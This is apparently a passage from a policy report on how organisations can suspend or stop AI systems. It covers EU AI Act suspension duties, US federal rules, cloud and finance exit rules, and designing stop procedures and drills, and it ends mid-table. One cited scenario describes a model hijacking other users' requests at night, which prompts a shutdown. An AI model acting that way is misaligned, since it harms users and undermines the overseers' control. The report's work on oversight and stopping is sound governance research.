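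Shared errors matter more than shared outages if the insurer is stopping its system because it does harm. A second model that works from the same prompt and the same faulty customer records may refuse the same claims. The insurer can check this in advance by running both systems on old claims with known answers. If each system is wrong on 10 per cent of claims and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 per cent. An overlap of 8 per cent would mean the second system repeats most of the first one's mistakes. An older program that applies fixed rules may be a better fallback than a newer model, even if it makes more errors in total, because its errors are likely to differ from those of the system being stopped.

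Those known answers have to come from people who can judge a claim. The insurer could reasonably let its handlers become too slow to settle 20 claims a day, as long as it keeps a few who can tell which system is right when the two disagree.

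## Legal duties to suspend, and what they assume

So far the insurer has been free to weigh the cost of stopping its system against the harm of continuing. The European Union's AI Act removes that choice for deployers of systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and AI inside some regulated products such as medical devices. A deployer that has reason to think such a system poses a risk must suspend it, even if doing so is expensive.

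The duty would probably not apply to the insurer itself. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but not settling claims. The list does cover a public office's use of AI to decide who is eligible for benefits.

### The AI Act's four provisions

| Provision | Who must act | Trigger | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Provider | Supplying a high-risk system | Enable the deployer's staff to override and interrupt it |
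| Article 26 | Deployer | Reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk | Inform the provider and the authority, and suspend use |
| Article 20 | Provider | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it |
| Article 79 | National authority | Sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk | Evaluate it and, if it breaches the Act, order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it |

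The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a low threshold for suspension, since the deployer needs only "reason to consider" that a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights may result. EU product law narrows this by counting only risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. Even so, a deployer under Article 26 might have to suspend at a 10 per cent chance of harm, whereas on the earlier calculation, which considered only costs, an insurer with the same five-day wait for its fallback should have held off until it was 62.5 per cent sure.

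Article 26 is less clear about how fast the deployer must suspend use, and for how long. It requires the deployer to inform the provider and the authority "without undue delay", but the duty to suspend that follows has no time limit of its own. Under the same article, police who are refused authorisation for certain biometric searches must stop "with immediate effect". The article also contains no test for when a deployer may switch the system back on.

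Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider must act immediately once it has reason to think its system breaches the Act. Withdrawal keeps the system from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it out of use where customers already have it. The provider has to inform deployers but doesn't have to give them advance notice. A benefits office could therefore lose its system as suddenly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5.

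The European Commission's *Article 79* sets no deadline for the authority's evaluation of an AI system. Once the authority finds a breach, the operator has at most 15 working days to deal with it. If the operator fails to do so, the authority can restrict or ban the system on the national market. However, *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that the rules on the stop capability give no public authority the power to invoke it, so an authority has to stop a system by other means, such as ordering its withdrawal.

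### What applies in December 2026

Most of this scheme does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed three of these four articles without changing the wording of any. Articles 14, 20 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in benefits or hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

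Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but an authority can order a correction under it only after finding a breach of a duty that already applies. For now, those duties are mainly the Act's transparency rules and its bans on the nine practices listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*, such as social scoring. The newest ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

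If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act's rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that installed a system in 2026 and left it unchanged might therefore have no duty under the Act to suspend it until August 2030. The office would also have a reason to keep an ageing model, because replacing it after December 2027 could count as a significant change and make the duties apply sooner.

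EU data protection law already forbids, in principle, decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. As code.europa.eu's *The Deployment of an AI System* explains, the prohibition applies even if the person never invokes it. Data protection authorities can also order an organisation to stop processing data, as Italy's did with ChatGPT in 2023.

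### Whether the deployer can see the risk

The duty to suspend assumes that a deployer can see the risk, turn the system off, and operate without it. The Act does a fair amount to help deployers see the risk, but leaves the other two conditions to contract. The provider must enable the deployer's staff to understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions. The deployer must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

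But the deployer must keep only the logs under its control, so a customer of a hosted system needs a contract clause to get the others. The deployer also monitors the system by following the provider's instructions. Providers and their suppliers must agree in writing on information and technical access, and the Omnibus introduced a fine for failing to do so. However, that agreement is meant to help the provider comply and does not give the benefits office any access.

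People who oversee a system also tend to trust it too much, which is known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that only providers have a duty to make overseers aware of this bias, although deployers control some of its causes, such as how the work is organised. An overseer who is given 300 cases a day may still defer to the system despite the provider's warning.

### Whether the deployer has a switch

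Under the Act, overseers must be able to interrupt the system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state", though only "as appropriate and proportionate" (European Commission, *Article 14*). "Safe state" refers to the system itself, so a benefits system that finishes its current record, saves its data and stops has halted safely, even if nobody receives a payment the next morning.

Providers must also describe their oversight measures in the technical documentation and the instructions for use. *The Law of Stop* argues that these rules have limited effect, because they apply before deployment and the only technical measures they name are those that help people interpret the output.

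*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 presupposes a control framework that is difficult to establish for AI agents in practice. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who notes that stopping an agent may require stopping each sub-agent it has set to work, and that ending its authority may be impractical where this would cause large economic losses. The paper proposes deriving every sub-agent's credentials from the main agent's, so that cancelling the main agent's credentials also cancels theirs. This would make the sub-agents easier to stop, but would not reduce the economic losses from stopping them.

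*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes a more selective control that would hold any action needing a person's approval and let the agent continue with the parts of its plan that don't depend on that action. This would keep more of the work going in ordinary use, but it doesn't help a deployer that has to suspend the whole agent.

### Whether the deployer can do without the system

The Act contains almost nothing on this. The deployer must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but they are there to supervise the system, and there may be far too few of them to do its work. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way for a provider to make a system robust, but doesn't require anyone to have one.

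Article 27 comes closest to a fallback duty. It requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the assessment must describe the measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms. An office could probably meet this requirement with a one-page description of who would call an emergency meeting.

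*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) concludes that until late 2027, whether a human fallback is real will be settled, "if at all, by contract". A contract can secure a supplier's help with a move. But when the fallback is the office's own staff, no supplier can promise that the office will keep its claims officers. The EU Data Act and the rules for financial firms go further than the AI Act in requiring a workable exit.

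### A benefits office that cannot stop

Suppose a public office receives 240 new benefit claims every working day and decides them only through an AI system. The system refuses a quarter of them, or 60 a day. Staff then find signs that one refusal in ten is wrong, and the provider needs 30 working days to fix the fault. The office still has 12 officers who could each decide 10 claims a day by hand.

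| What the office does for 30 working days | What happens to the 7,200 claimants |
|---|---|
| Keeps the system running | About 180 are wrongly refused |
| Suspends it and decides claims by hand | 3,600 get a decision and 3,600 are left waiting |
| Suspends it, decides claims by hand and pays everyone else provisionally | Nobody waits for money, but about 810 ineligible people are paid |
| Keeps the system for approvals and has officers decide every refusal | Nobody waits, and officers can correct the wrongful refusals |

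Article 26 bars the office from running the system as before. If the office suspends it and does nothing else, the officers will need another 30 working days to clear the backlog, even if no new claims arrive. National welfare law still obliges the office to decide claims and pay those entitled.

The AI Act doesn't resolve this conflict. Article 26 preserves a deployer's other legal duties, but only in relation to following the instructions and appointing overseers. It has no equivalent provision for suspension. A court might see no conflict, since an office with 24 officers could have obeyed both laws. On that view, the office is in breach whatever it does now, because of staffing decisions it made years earlier.

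Provisional payment is probably the kindest way to suspend. If each provisional payment is €500, the office pays €405,000 to ineligible people, some of which it may recover, and nobody misses the rent. But the office needs legal authority to pay before it decides, and payment software that works without the AI system. The courts in Idaho could order the state to restore people's earlier budgets, but new claimants have no earlier amount to restore.

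Having officers decide every refusal looks like the best option because it takes only half their time, but it may not count as suspension, since the office would still be using the system. The office could argue that the system no longer presents the risk once people decide every refusal. That reading seems sensible, provided the officers really reconsider each case, but nobody has tested it. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 26, which could settle the point. The system would still be high-risk with officers deciding refusals, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on classification.

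A company that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so in some countries the benefits office might face no fine.

### Federal agencies in the United States

American federal agencies must, with some exceptions, discontinue any "high-impact" use of AI that doesn't meet minimum practices. This duty comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put the minimum practices in place, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal.

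An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency must report each waiver to the budget office, so the office can see where agencies have found compliance impractical.

The American rule requires a federal agency to stop using a system when the agency has skipped a required practice, even if the system works well, while Article 26 requires a European deployer to suspend use because of a risk, even if the deployer has followed every rule. The American memorandum is an instruction to the executive branch rather than a statute. It doesn't cover national security systems, so it would not have governed much of the military's removal of Claude.

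Unlike Article 26, the waiver explicitly covers agencies that can't do without their systems. If the benefits office were a federal agency, it could ask to continue on the grounds that stopping would leave 3,600 people waiting. But the waiver becomes easier to justify as an agency becomes more dependent on its system. An agency that let all its claims officers go would have a much stronger case than one that kept them. A waiver that expired unless the agency had built a fallback would avoid this problem.

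The most complete treatment of fallbacks is in the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The framework is voluntary guidance for any organisation. Its item Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use.

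The suggested actions reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4* include regularly reviewing plans for backup systems that keep the work going, setting thresholds at which a system should be bypassed, and working out how a stop would affect connected systems. They also include preserving material for later review and setting criteria for bringing a system back. The AI Act's duty to suspend doesn't call for backup plans or criteria for return. An organisation that followed Manage 2.4 would be much better able to comply with Article 26, but the guidance sets no minimum standard, so an organisation can claim to follow it after doing very little.

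### The Dutch SyRI judgment

Courts can also order a stop. SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government system that linked personal data from many public bodies to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. A coalition of civil rights groups sued the state in 2018. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had not disclosed the risk model, and the court found the system insufficiently transparent and verifiable. The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

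As in Houston, the people affected didn't have to prove that any particular result was wrong. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the state had not given it enough information to check whether SyRI struck a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy.

Stopping SyRI caused little disruption, largely because no essential service depended on it. It produced leads for investigators, who could go back to finding cases by other means, and benefit payments continued. The judgment is therefore good evidence that a court can end an opaque system, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if the system were the only way to pay people.

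A court in that position might postpone the stop. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found the rules for calculating basic unemployment benefits unconstitutional but left them in force until the end of the year, so that people would still be paid while parliament replaced the rules. The case did not involve AI, but a benefits office without a fallback would raise the same difficulty. The deployer's inability to stop would then determine how long an unlawful system kept running.

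### Whether a stop that nobody can use counts as oversight

On a formal reading of the law, the benefits office is in breach of its duty to suspend even though it is unable to comply. EU law is already similarly strict about illegal state aid. A government ordered to recover such aid can plead only that recovery is absolutely impossible, and the Court of Justice regularly rejects practical difficulty as an excuse.

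*The Law of Stop* interprets Article 14 as a duty on the provider to supply a system that the deployer's overseers can interrupt, which fits the formal reading. Under that reading, a provider that delivers a working stop button has met its duty, and the deployer is responsible for whether it can operate without the system. The formal reading is easy to apply and doesn't reward a deployer for being unprepared.

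Its main defect is that it gives some deployers an incentive not to look for risks. The duty to suspend begins when the deployer has reason to consider that there is a risk, so an office that knows it can't stop using the system is better off not finding such a reason. It can do only the monitoring that the instructions require and commission no audits. Blame can also fall unfairly on an officer who has a stop button but no fallback. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports an analysis of Article 14 by the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who warns that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", absorbing responsibility for failures that the person could not realistically have prevented.

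The ability to stop a system has to exist before the system goes into use. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* takes this view of Article 14, which it reads as requiring a human who can override the system, not merely one who is present. Ben Green reaches a similar conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people often can't perform the oversight that policies assign to them, and that such policies then lend legitimacy to flawed systems. He would require an agency to show that its proposed form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

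The AI Act's wording gives this view some support. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and Article 26 requires that overseers have authority and support. An officer who can't stop the system without cutting off thousands of claimants arguably has neither. But the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and the EU added no fallback requirement when it reopened the law in 2026, so a court may hesitate to add one.

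The other objection is cost. Keeping 12 more officers ready for a suspension that may never come is expensive. For some systems, no human fallback is possible at any price, and the substantive answer would forbid deploying them even if they do far more good than harm. That is too strict for AI that sorts job applications, since an employer can usually postpone hiring for a month. It is much easier to defend for a benefits office, because claimants can't take their claims elsewhere.

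## Rules that require a workable exit

The AI Act requires a deployer to suspend a risky system but not to prepare another way of doing the work. Laws on cloud services, finance and public purchasing deal more directly with whether a customer can leave a supplier. Some require particular contract terms. Others require an exit plan, a written plan for ending a supply arrangement without interrupting the work, and a few also require the customer to test it.

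If the insurer from the earlier examples is in the EU, the finance rules apply to it, and the cloud rules probably do too.

### Leaving a cloud service under the EU Data Act

Since 12 September 2025, the Data Act's switching rules have let customers of "data processing services" (roughly, cloud services) move to another provider or to their own computers. Deloitte Legal explains that the contract can't require more than two months' notice, and that a transition period of usually 30 days follows. During the transition, the provider must give reasonable help and keep the service running, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*. The transition can last up to seven months in exceptional cases, and the customer may also extend it. The customer then has at least 30 more days to download its data, as Loyens & Loeff notes.

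If the insurer uses this right on 15 October 2027, the day it discovers the errors, the notice period ends on 15 December and the transition ends on 14 January 2028, 13 weeks after notice. Checking its 40 workflows on a new model takes 120 person-weeks, so the insurer needs about ten people to finish in time. That is demanding but possible, and the insurer could extend the transition if it had fewer people.

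It is less clear whether the Act releases the insurer from the roughly €2.4 million in fees it owes to the end of 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* points out that nobody has settled whether a customer can use the Act to end a fixed-term contract early, or only to have its data transferred. The insurer saves nothing if it can only move its data. If it can end the contract, it pays about €0.5 million for the 13 weeks and saves €1.9 million, less any penalty for leaving early.

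From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, including for moving data out. Until then, they may charge no more than the switch costs them. The ban will save the insurer very little. Its 50 million passages of text take up about 80 gigabytes, and their embeddings take up roughly 300 more if each has 1,536 numbers. At an illustrative $0.09 a gigabyte, moving all of this costs about $35, while checking the workflows costs $480,000. At the same rate, a broadcaster moving a petabyte of video would save $90,000.

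Enforcement is at an early stage. Germany's law putting its Federal Network Agency in charge took effect only on 30 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

### What a customer could take from a hosted model

The Act defines a data processing service as one that gives on-demand network access to a shared pool of scalable computing resources. No court seems to have decided whether a hosted AI model fits this definition. A company that pays for a model by the token uses shared computers over a network, in whatever amount it needs. But a provider could argue that it sells one particular model's answers and that the computers are incidental.

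Greenberg Traurig describes the same dispute over resellers and many kinds of software sold as a service. The outcome may depend on whether a court looks at the infrastructure or at what the customer receives. A cloud company that sells access to models alongside its servers would probably struggle to argue that the Act doesn't apply to it. A software firm that sells a claims tool and rents the model from someone else has a better case, and it may be the only company the insurer has a contract with.

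If the Act does apply, the insurer can take its "exportable data". This means the data it put in and the data and metadata that its use generated, except for the intellectual property or trade secrets of the provider or a third party. Taylor Wessing explains that the contract has to list every category of data the customer can take, along with any exclusions for trade secrets. According to Loyens & Loeff, a provider can hold back data about the internal functioning of its service if exporting it would put trade secrets at risk, as long as this doesn't impede or delay the switch. The table applies these definitions to the insurer's system.

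| Part of the system | Likely treatment | Value after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Claims records and uploaded documents | Exportable | Full |
| Prompts | Exportable, as the insurer's own content | Good, after retesting |
| Logs of inputs and answers | Mostly exportable, perhaps without technical details | Needed to find past errors |
| Embeddings | Probably exportable, since the insurer's use generated them | None without the same embedding model |
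| Fine-tuned weights | Open to dispute, since they modify the provider's model | Little without that model |
| The model itself | The provider's trade secret | Not available |

The Act therefore helps the insurer keep its records, but not the behaviour of the model it built its work around. CMS's *Data Act and Cloud Service Providers (Part 2)* explains that providers of basic infrastructure, such as servers and networks, must take reasonable measures to help the customer get comparable results from its new provider. Other providers mainly have to offer open interfaces and export data in a machine-readable format. A hosted model would probably fall in the second group, so the old provider would have no duty to help the insurer's next model perform as well.

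### The dispute over older contracts

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the switching rules. The proposal is in the data part of the Digital Omnibus package, which is not yet law. A separate part postponed the AI Act's duties. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

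Two new exemptions would cover contracts signed by 12 September 2025, one for services the provider has mostly adapted to a particular customer and one for small and medium-sized providers. Neither covers basic infrastructure, and the ban on switching charges would still apply. As Taylor Wessing presents it, the argument for the first exemption is that such contracts often took long negotiations and would be expensive to reopen.

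Two parliamentary committees want to delete both exemptions. According to Simmons & Simmons, they are concerned that the exemptions would favour established suppliers for years, and that providers would relabel ordinary products as custom-made to avoid the rules.

The worry about relabelling seems justified for AI. A supplier could plausibly argue that a claims tool with custom screens, tuned prompts and a fine-tuned model is mostly adapted to the insurer. The insurer's contract started in January 2025, so it is old enough to qualify for the exemption, which would last until the contract expires. An automatic renewal may not count as an expiry, in which case the contract could stay exempt from the switching rules for as long as the insurer keeps missing the notice deadline.

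### Exit plans in finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers digital services that a firm receives on an ongoing basis, so it applies to hosted models much more clearly than the Data Act does.

Article 28 requires an exit strategy for every such service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory duties or harming its clients. It must identify alternatives, plan the move, and test and review the plan. A more detailed EU regulation adds that plans must be realistic and rest on plausible scenarios. The strategy must allow for both the supplier's collapse and a decline in service quality, so it should cover a claims system that has begun to make errors.

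Article 30 requires every contract to include termination rights, minimum notice periods and the return of data in an accessible format. For critical functions, the supplier must also agree to keep working through a transition period that suits the complexity of the service. The NHS negotiated 24 months of such help from Palantir. An EU bank can tell its supplier that the law requires a transition period, but they must still agree on its length and price.

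The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks and insurers to plan for both a planned exit from an important supplier, made for commercial or strategic reasons, and a stressed exit, in which the supplier has failed or cut off the service. The regulator has no preferred method for a stressed exit and accepts temporary measures that would be unsuitable in the long run, as long as important services continue. It also expects firms to test their plans.

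Insolvency is the usual example of a stressed exit, but a solvent supplier that is willing to continue can also be forced to stop service, as Anthropic was when it had to disable Fable 5. A transition period is useless then, so the insurer has to rely on what it already has, such as exported logs, copies of its prompts, staff who can settle claims, and a second model it has already approved.

Supervisors have published little about whether exit plans would work. In 2024 the European Central Bank reported that more than 10 per cent of banks' contracts for critical functions did not comply with the rules. This figure covers only the contracts, which are much easier to inspect than a bank's ability to leave a supplier. A bank can have every required clause and a plan that names another supplier without ever having moved any work to that supplier.

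### Supervising the suppliers themselves

A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found third-party AI in 53 per cent of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Many of these firms also rely on the same few cloud companies. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) traces the UK's response to a 2021 warning from the Bank's Financial Policy Committee that this reliance could threaten financial stability.

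The Treasury can now designate a supplier as a critical third party, which puts the supplier's most important services under the financial regulators' supervision. It first designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, whose supervision began on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). In November it added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). A parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*).

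The EU has a similar regime under DORA. Its first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the largest cloud companies but not Anthropic or OpenAI. A bank that rents Claude through Amazon therefore uses a supervised host, but the model's developer was not on that list.

British regulators can require designated suppliers to run scenario tests, report incidents and undergo expert reviews, as Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* describes. These measures mostly make a supplier less likely to fail. The rule on exit requires a designated supplier to have arrangements for ending a service in an orderly way and returning customers' data. But financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans, as International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* points out.

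Supervisors who read many customers' fallback plans can also warn of a problem that no single customer can see. Suppose ten insurers use the same model, and each names the same second provider as its fallback. Each insurer tests its plan alone, and every test succeeds. If the first provider then fails, all ten will switch to the second at once, and it may not have enough computing capacity for them.

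### Public purchasing

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget directed federal agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI. The direction is in memorandum M-25-22, issued with the memorandum on high-impact AI. M-25-22 calls for contract terms on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, and clear licensing and pricing. It binds agencies, so it affects a supplier only through its contract with an agency.

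The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for other agencies, spent much of 2026 drafting a standard AI clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), included a portability paragraph that would have required suppliers to use open formats and let agencies export everything, including conversation histories and custom knowledge bases, in a form that another system could rebuild. The draft also barred suppliers from creating "vendor dependencies".

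GSA revised the clause in June and issued it at the end of September as a class deviation, which let contracting officers use it before formal rulemaking, still to come. It took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final clause lets the government suspend its use of a model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the performance problem. If the government ends the contract for cause, the final version also caps what the supplier must pay towards decommissioning at 25 per cent of the affected order's value.

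The most useful terms for switching models concern evaluation. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that before replacing a model, the supplier must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions side by side. This overlap should last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The agency may also run its own tests on the system its staff use, and the supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. An agency with the insurer's 40 workflows would need 28 people to check them all in 30 days, so it would probably have to choose which to check first.

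The customer has less time when the supplier doesn't control the model. If another company retires it, the supplier only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to get access to the replacement. Zava gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic announced on 30 September that it would retire the model on 30 November, 61 days later. OpenAI had scheduled its own evaluation tools to shut down on the same day, so a customer that used them to compare models would have had to replace its tests as well.

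One paragraph requires the supplier to permanently delete government data and custom work at the end of the contract, including fine-tuned weights, embeddings and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects confidential data, but an agency that leaves in a hurry and hasn't exported its logs by then will lose them. The March draft had a portability paragraph, but neither Zava nor Will mentions one in the final clause, so agencies should check the wording before relying on one.

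The EU's model clauses for AI procurement, which a group of public buyers updated in 2025, are voluntary. They turn AI Act requirements, such as those on documentation and human oversight, into contract terms and provide for handing over data sets. They leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract. A public body that used them would still have to negotiate a notice period and the supplier's help in moving off the system.

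### A document, a contract term or a test

| Rule | Document | Contract term | Test of the customer's exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | A list of what the customer can export | Yes | No |
| DORA | An exit plan | Yes | Yes, in a form the firm chooses |
| Bank of England's stressed exit | An exit plan | Yes | Yes, in a form the firm chooses |
| UK critical third parties regime | The supplier's self-assessment | No | No, although the supplier tests its own resilience |
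| US memorandum M-25-22 | No separate exit plan | Yes | No |
| GSA clause | Notices of changes to the model | Yes | No, but the agency may test a successor |
| EU model clauses | Technical documents | Yes, if the buyer adopts them | No |

Only the finance rules require firms to test whether they can leave a supplier, and a discussion around a table might count as a test. Public bodies, including the benefits office with too few claims officers, mostly get contract terms instead. In some cases public bodies seem to need the test more, since benefit claimants have nowhere else to go, while a bank's customers can often move to another bank.

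Tran ranked a tested migration above a contractual right to leave, and by that standard the finance rules are clearly the strongest of these.

### Objections from suppliers and customers

Suppliers object mainly to the burden. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, told GSA that the agency's June draft could burden some companies disproportionately and that the duties it passed down to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) note in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that an AI provider several steps down the supply chain may not know it is supporting a federal contract. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

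GSA responded by narrowing the clause, so its duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. That is sensible, but it gives the agency less control over the company that decides when to retire the model. Under the softer wording, an agency that gets no access to the successor model has to show that its supplier's efforts were unreasonable, which it probably won't manage within a 30-day window.

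Another objection is that a right to leave raises prices. Suppose a supplier charges €2.5 million for a one-year contract but €2 million a year for a three-year contract. If customers can take the lower price and leave after a year, the supplier will stop offering it. The usual reply is to allow a proportionate penalty for leaving early. The Data Act already permits this, and governments want to state it more explicitly. A customer that left after one year could repay the €500,000 discount it had received. If it had to pay the remaining €4 million instead, the right to leave would be of little use because leaving would save it no money.

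British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If the suppliers pay, they may pass some of the cost on to their customers.

An exit plan needs a replacement that keeps essential work going, even if it isn't as good as the original. Customers complain, however, that an exit right is of little use when there is no good substitute, as the Pentagon found on its classified networks. The lack of rivals is partly a matter for competition policy. The Commission is investigating interoperability, prices and contract terms in the cloud market and expects to finish by May 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons.

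Testing is also expensive. In the earlier example, a fallback that is always ready was worth up to €81,000 a year, while rehearsing the move of all 40 workflows would cost about $480,000. Doing that every year would be wasteful, but the insurer could rehearse the four most important workflows for $48,000.

Without a requirement, the insurer might not rehearse even those. The €81,000 includes harm to claimants, and when claimants bear most of the harm, the fallback is worth nothing to the insurer financially. This is the best argument for letting a supervisor require a test that the insurer would not choose to pay for.

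## Building and testing the ability to stop

If an insurer has made no preparations to stop an AI deployment, a test will show only that it cannot stop it. The components of the ability to stop have a natural order because most depend on earlier ones.

### From the inventory to the restart

The insurer starts with an inventory of the AI it uses. For each system it records the model and version, the company that hosts it, the person responsible for it, and every department or program that uses the output. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that AI developers keep similar records of who has access to a model, how they access it, and where it runs. Asking departments what they use will miss the scanner that nobody thinks of as AI, so the insurer should also check its invoices, access keys and outgoing network traffic. To find uses that nobody reported, engineers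 sometimes switch a system off briefly at a quiet hour and see who complains. This test will probably miss infrequent uses, such as a forecast that runs once a quarter.

Next, someone needs the authority to act on the inventory. Adobe's head of AI and data governance writes in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance* that ethics officers and governance councils can generally flag a problem but not stop a model. The power to stop it usually lies with someone whose main job is to ship products. Adobe gives every AI system a named owner, and its steering committee reports to the trust and security organisation instead of the product team. The article has no figures on how common the problem is. Its advice still fits the insurer well, because a claims director whose bonus depends on fast settlements shouldn't be the only person who can stop the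 claims system.

That person also has to be reachable. In a scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. The chief executive is asleep, but the written plan allows the leader of the security team on duty to shut the model down, and the leader does so. They also describe the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line pause it. A claims handler who sees twenty absurd refusals in a morning could similarly be allowed to pause that one function.

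People who have the authority to stop a system may not use it. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* argues that people probably wouldn't press a stop button, citing OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and saw him return within days. The comparison is loose, because removing a popular chief executive is much harder than pausing software. But managers do need to know that stopping a profitable system on good grounds won't end their careers, even if they turn out to be wrong.

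People will also hesitate to stop a system if their only option is to shut it down completely. O'Brien and colleagues sort a developer's options into restricting users, limiting how often they can use the model, removing capabilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. They suggest a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for shutdown. A deployer can manage with fewer levels.

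| Scope | Example at the insurer | Who can order it | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function | The system may approve claims but not refuse them | Any senior handler | Handlers decide the refusals |
| One model | Every product that uses the model stops | The named person or a deputy | Another model, or handlers |
| Everything | All AI stops, for example after a break-in | Any two of four named people | Handlers and older software |

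Each process needs a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without causing harm. For the insurer, this depends on the suspected error. If the system is refusing valid claims, payments it has already approved can go out, but refusal letters should wait. If it is overpaying, the payments should wait. An AI system that monitors hospital patients for signs of collapse can't simply stop, so its safe state has to include an alarm telling the nurses to watch the patients themselves.

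O'Brien and colleagues suggest falling back on an earlier model, software without AI, or people. An earlier model is usually the quickest to bring in, but it may share the fault. In their night-time scenario, the company won't return to its older models until it has checked them for the same behaviour. The insurer also has to decide in advance how much work the fallback must do to count as working, say 80 per cent of normal claims, with the urgent ones first.

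Last, the insurer should write the procedure for restarting before any stop, when nobody is pressing for a date. The insurer could rerun old claims with known answers, including the ones that went wrong, then give the system 5 per cent of new claims while handlers check every decision. O'Brien and colleagues want much stricter requirements for models capable of catastrophe, including testing by outsiders. They also recommend exempting emergencies from a supplier's uptime promises, so that the supplier isn't under contractual pressure to restart a dangerous model. They cite the COVID-19 vaccine trials as a precedent for independent approval. After a participant fell ill, an outside safety board could investigate and recommend whether to resume the trial, and regulators reviewed its advice.

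### A drill with a two-minute halt

Suppose the insurer runs a drill. On a Monday morning, a handler submits an invented report of strange refusals. The claims system keeps serving real customers while the fallback team works on copies of their claims. Engineers test the halt separately, late on a Sunday, when few claims arrive.

| Measure | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
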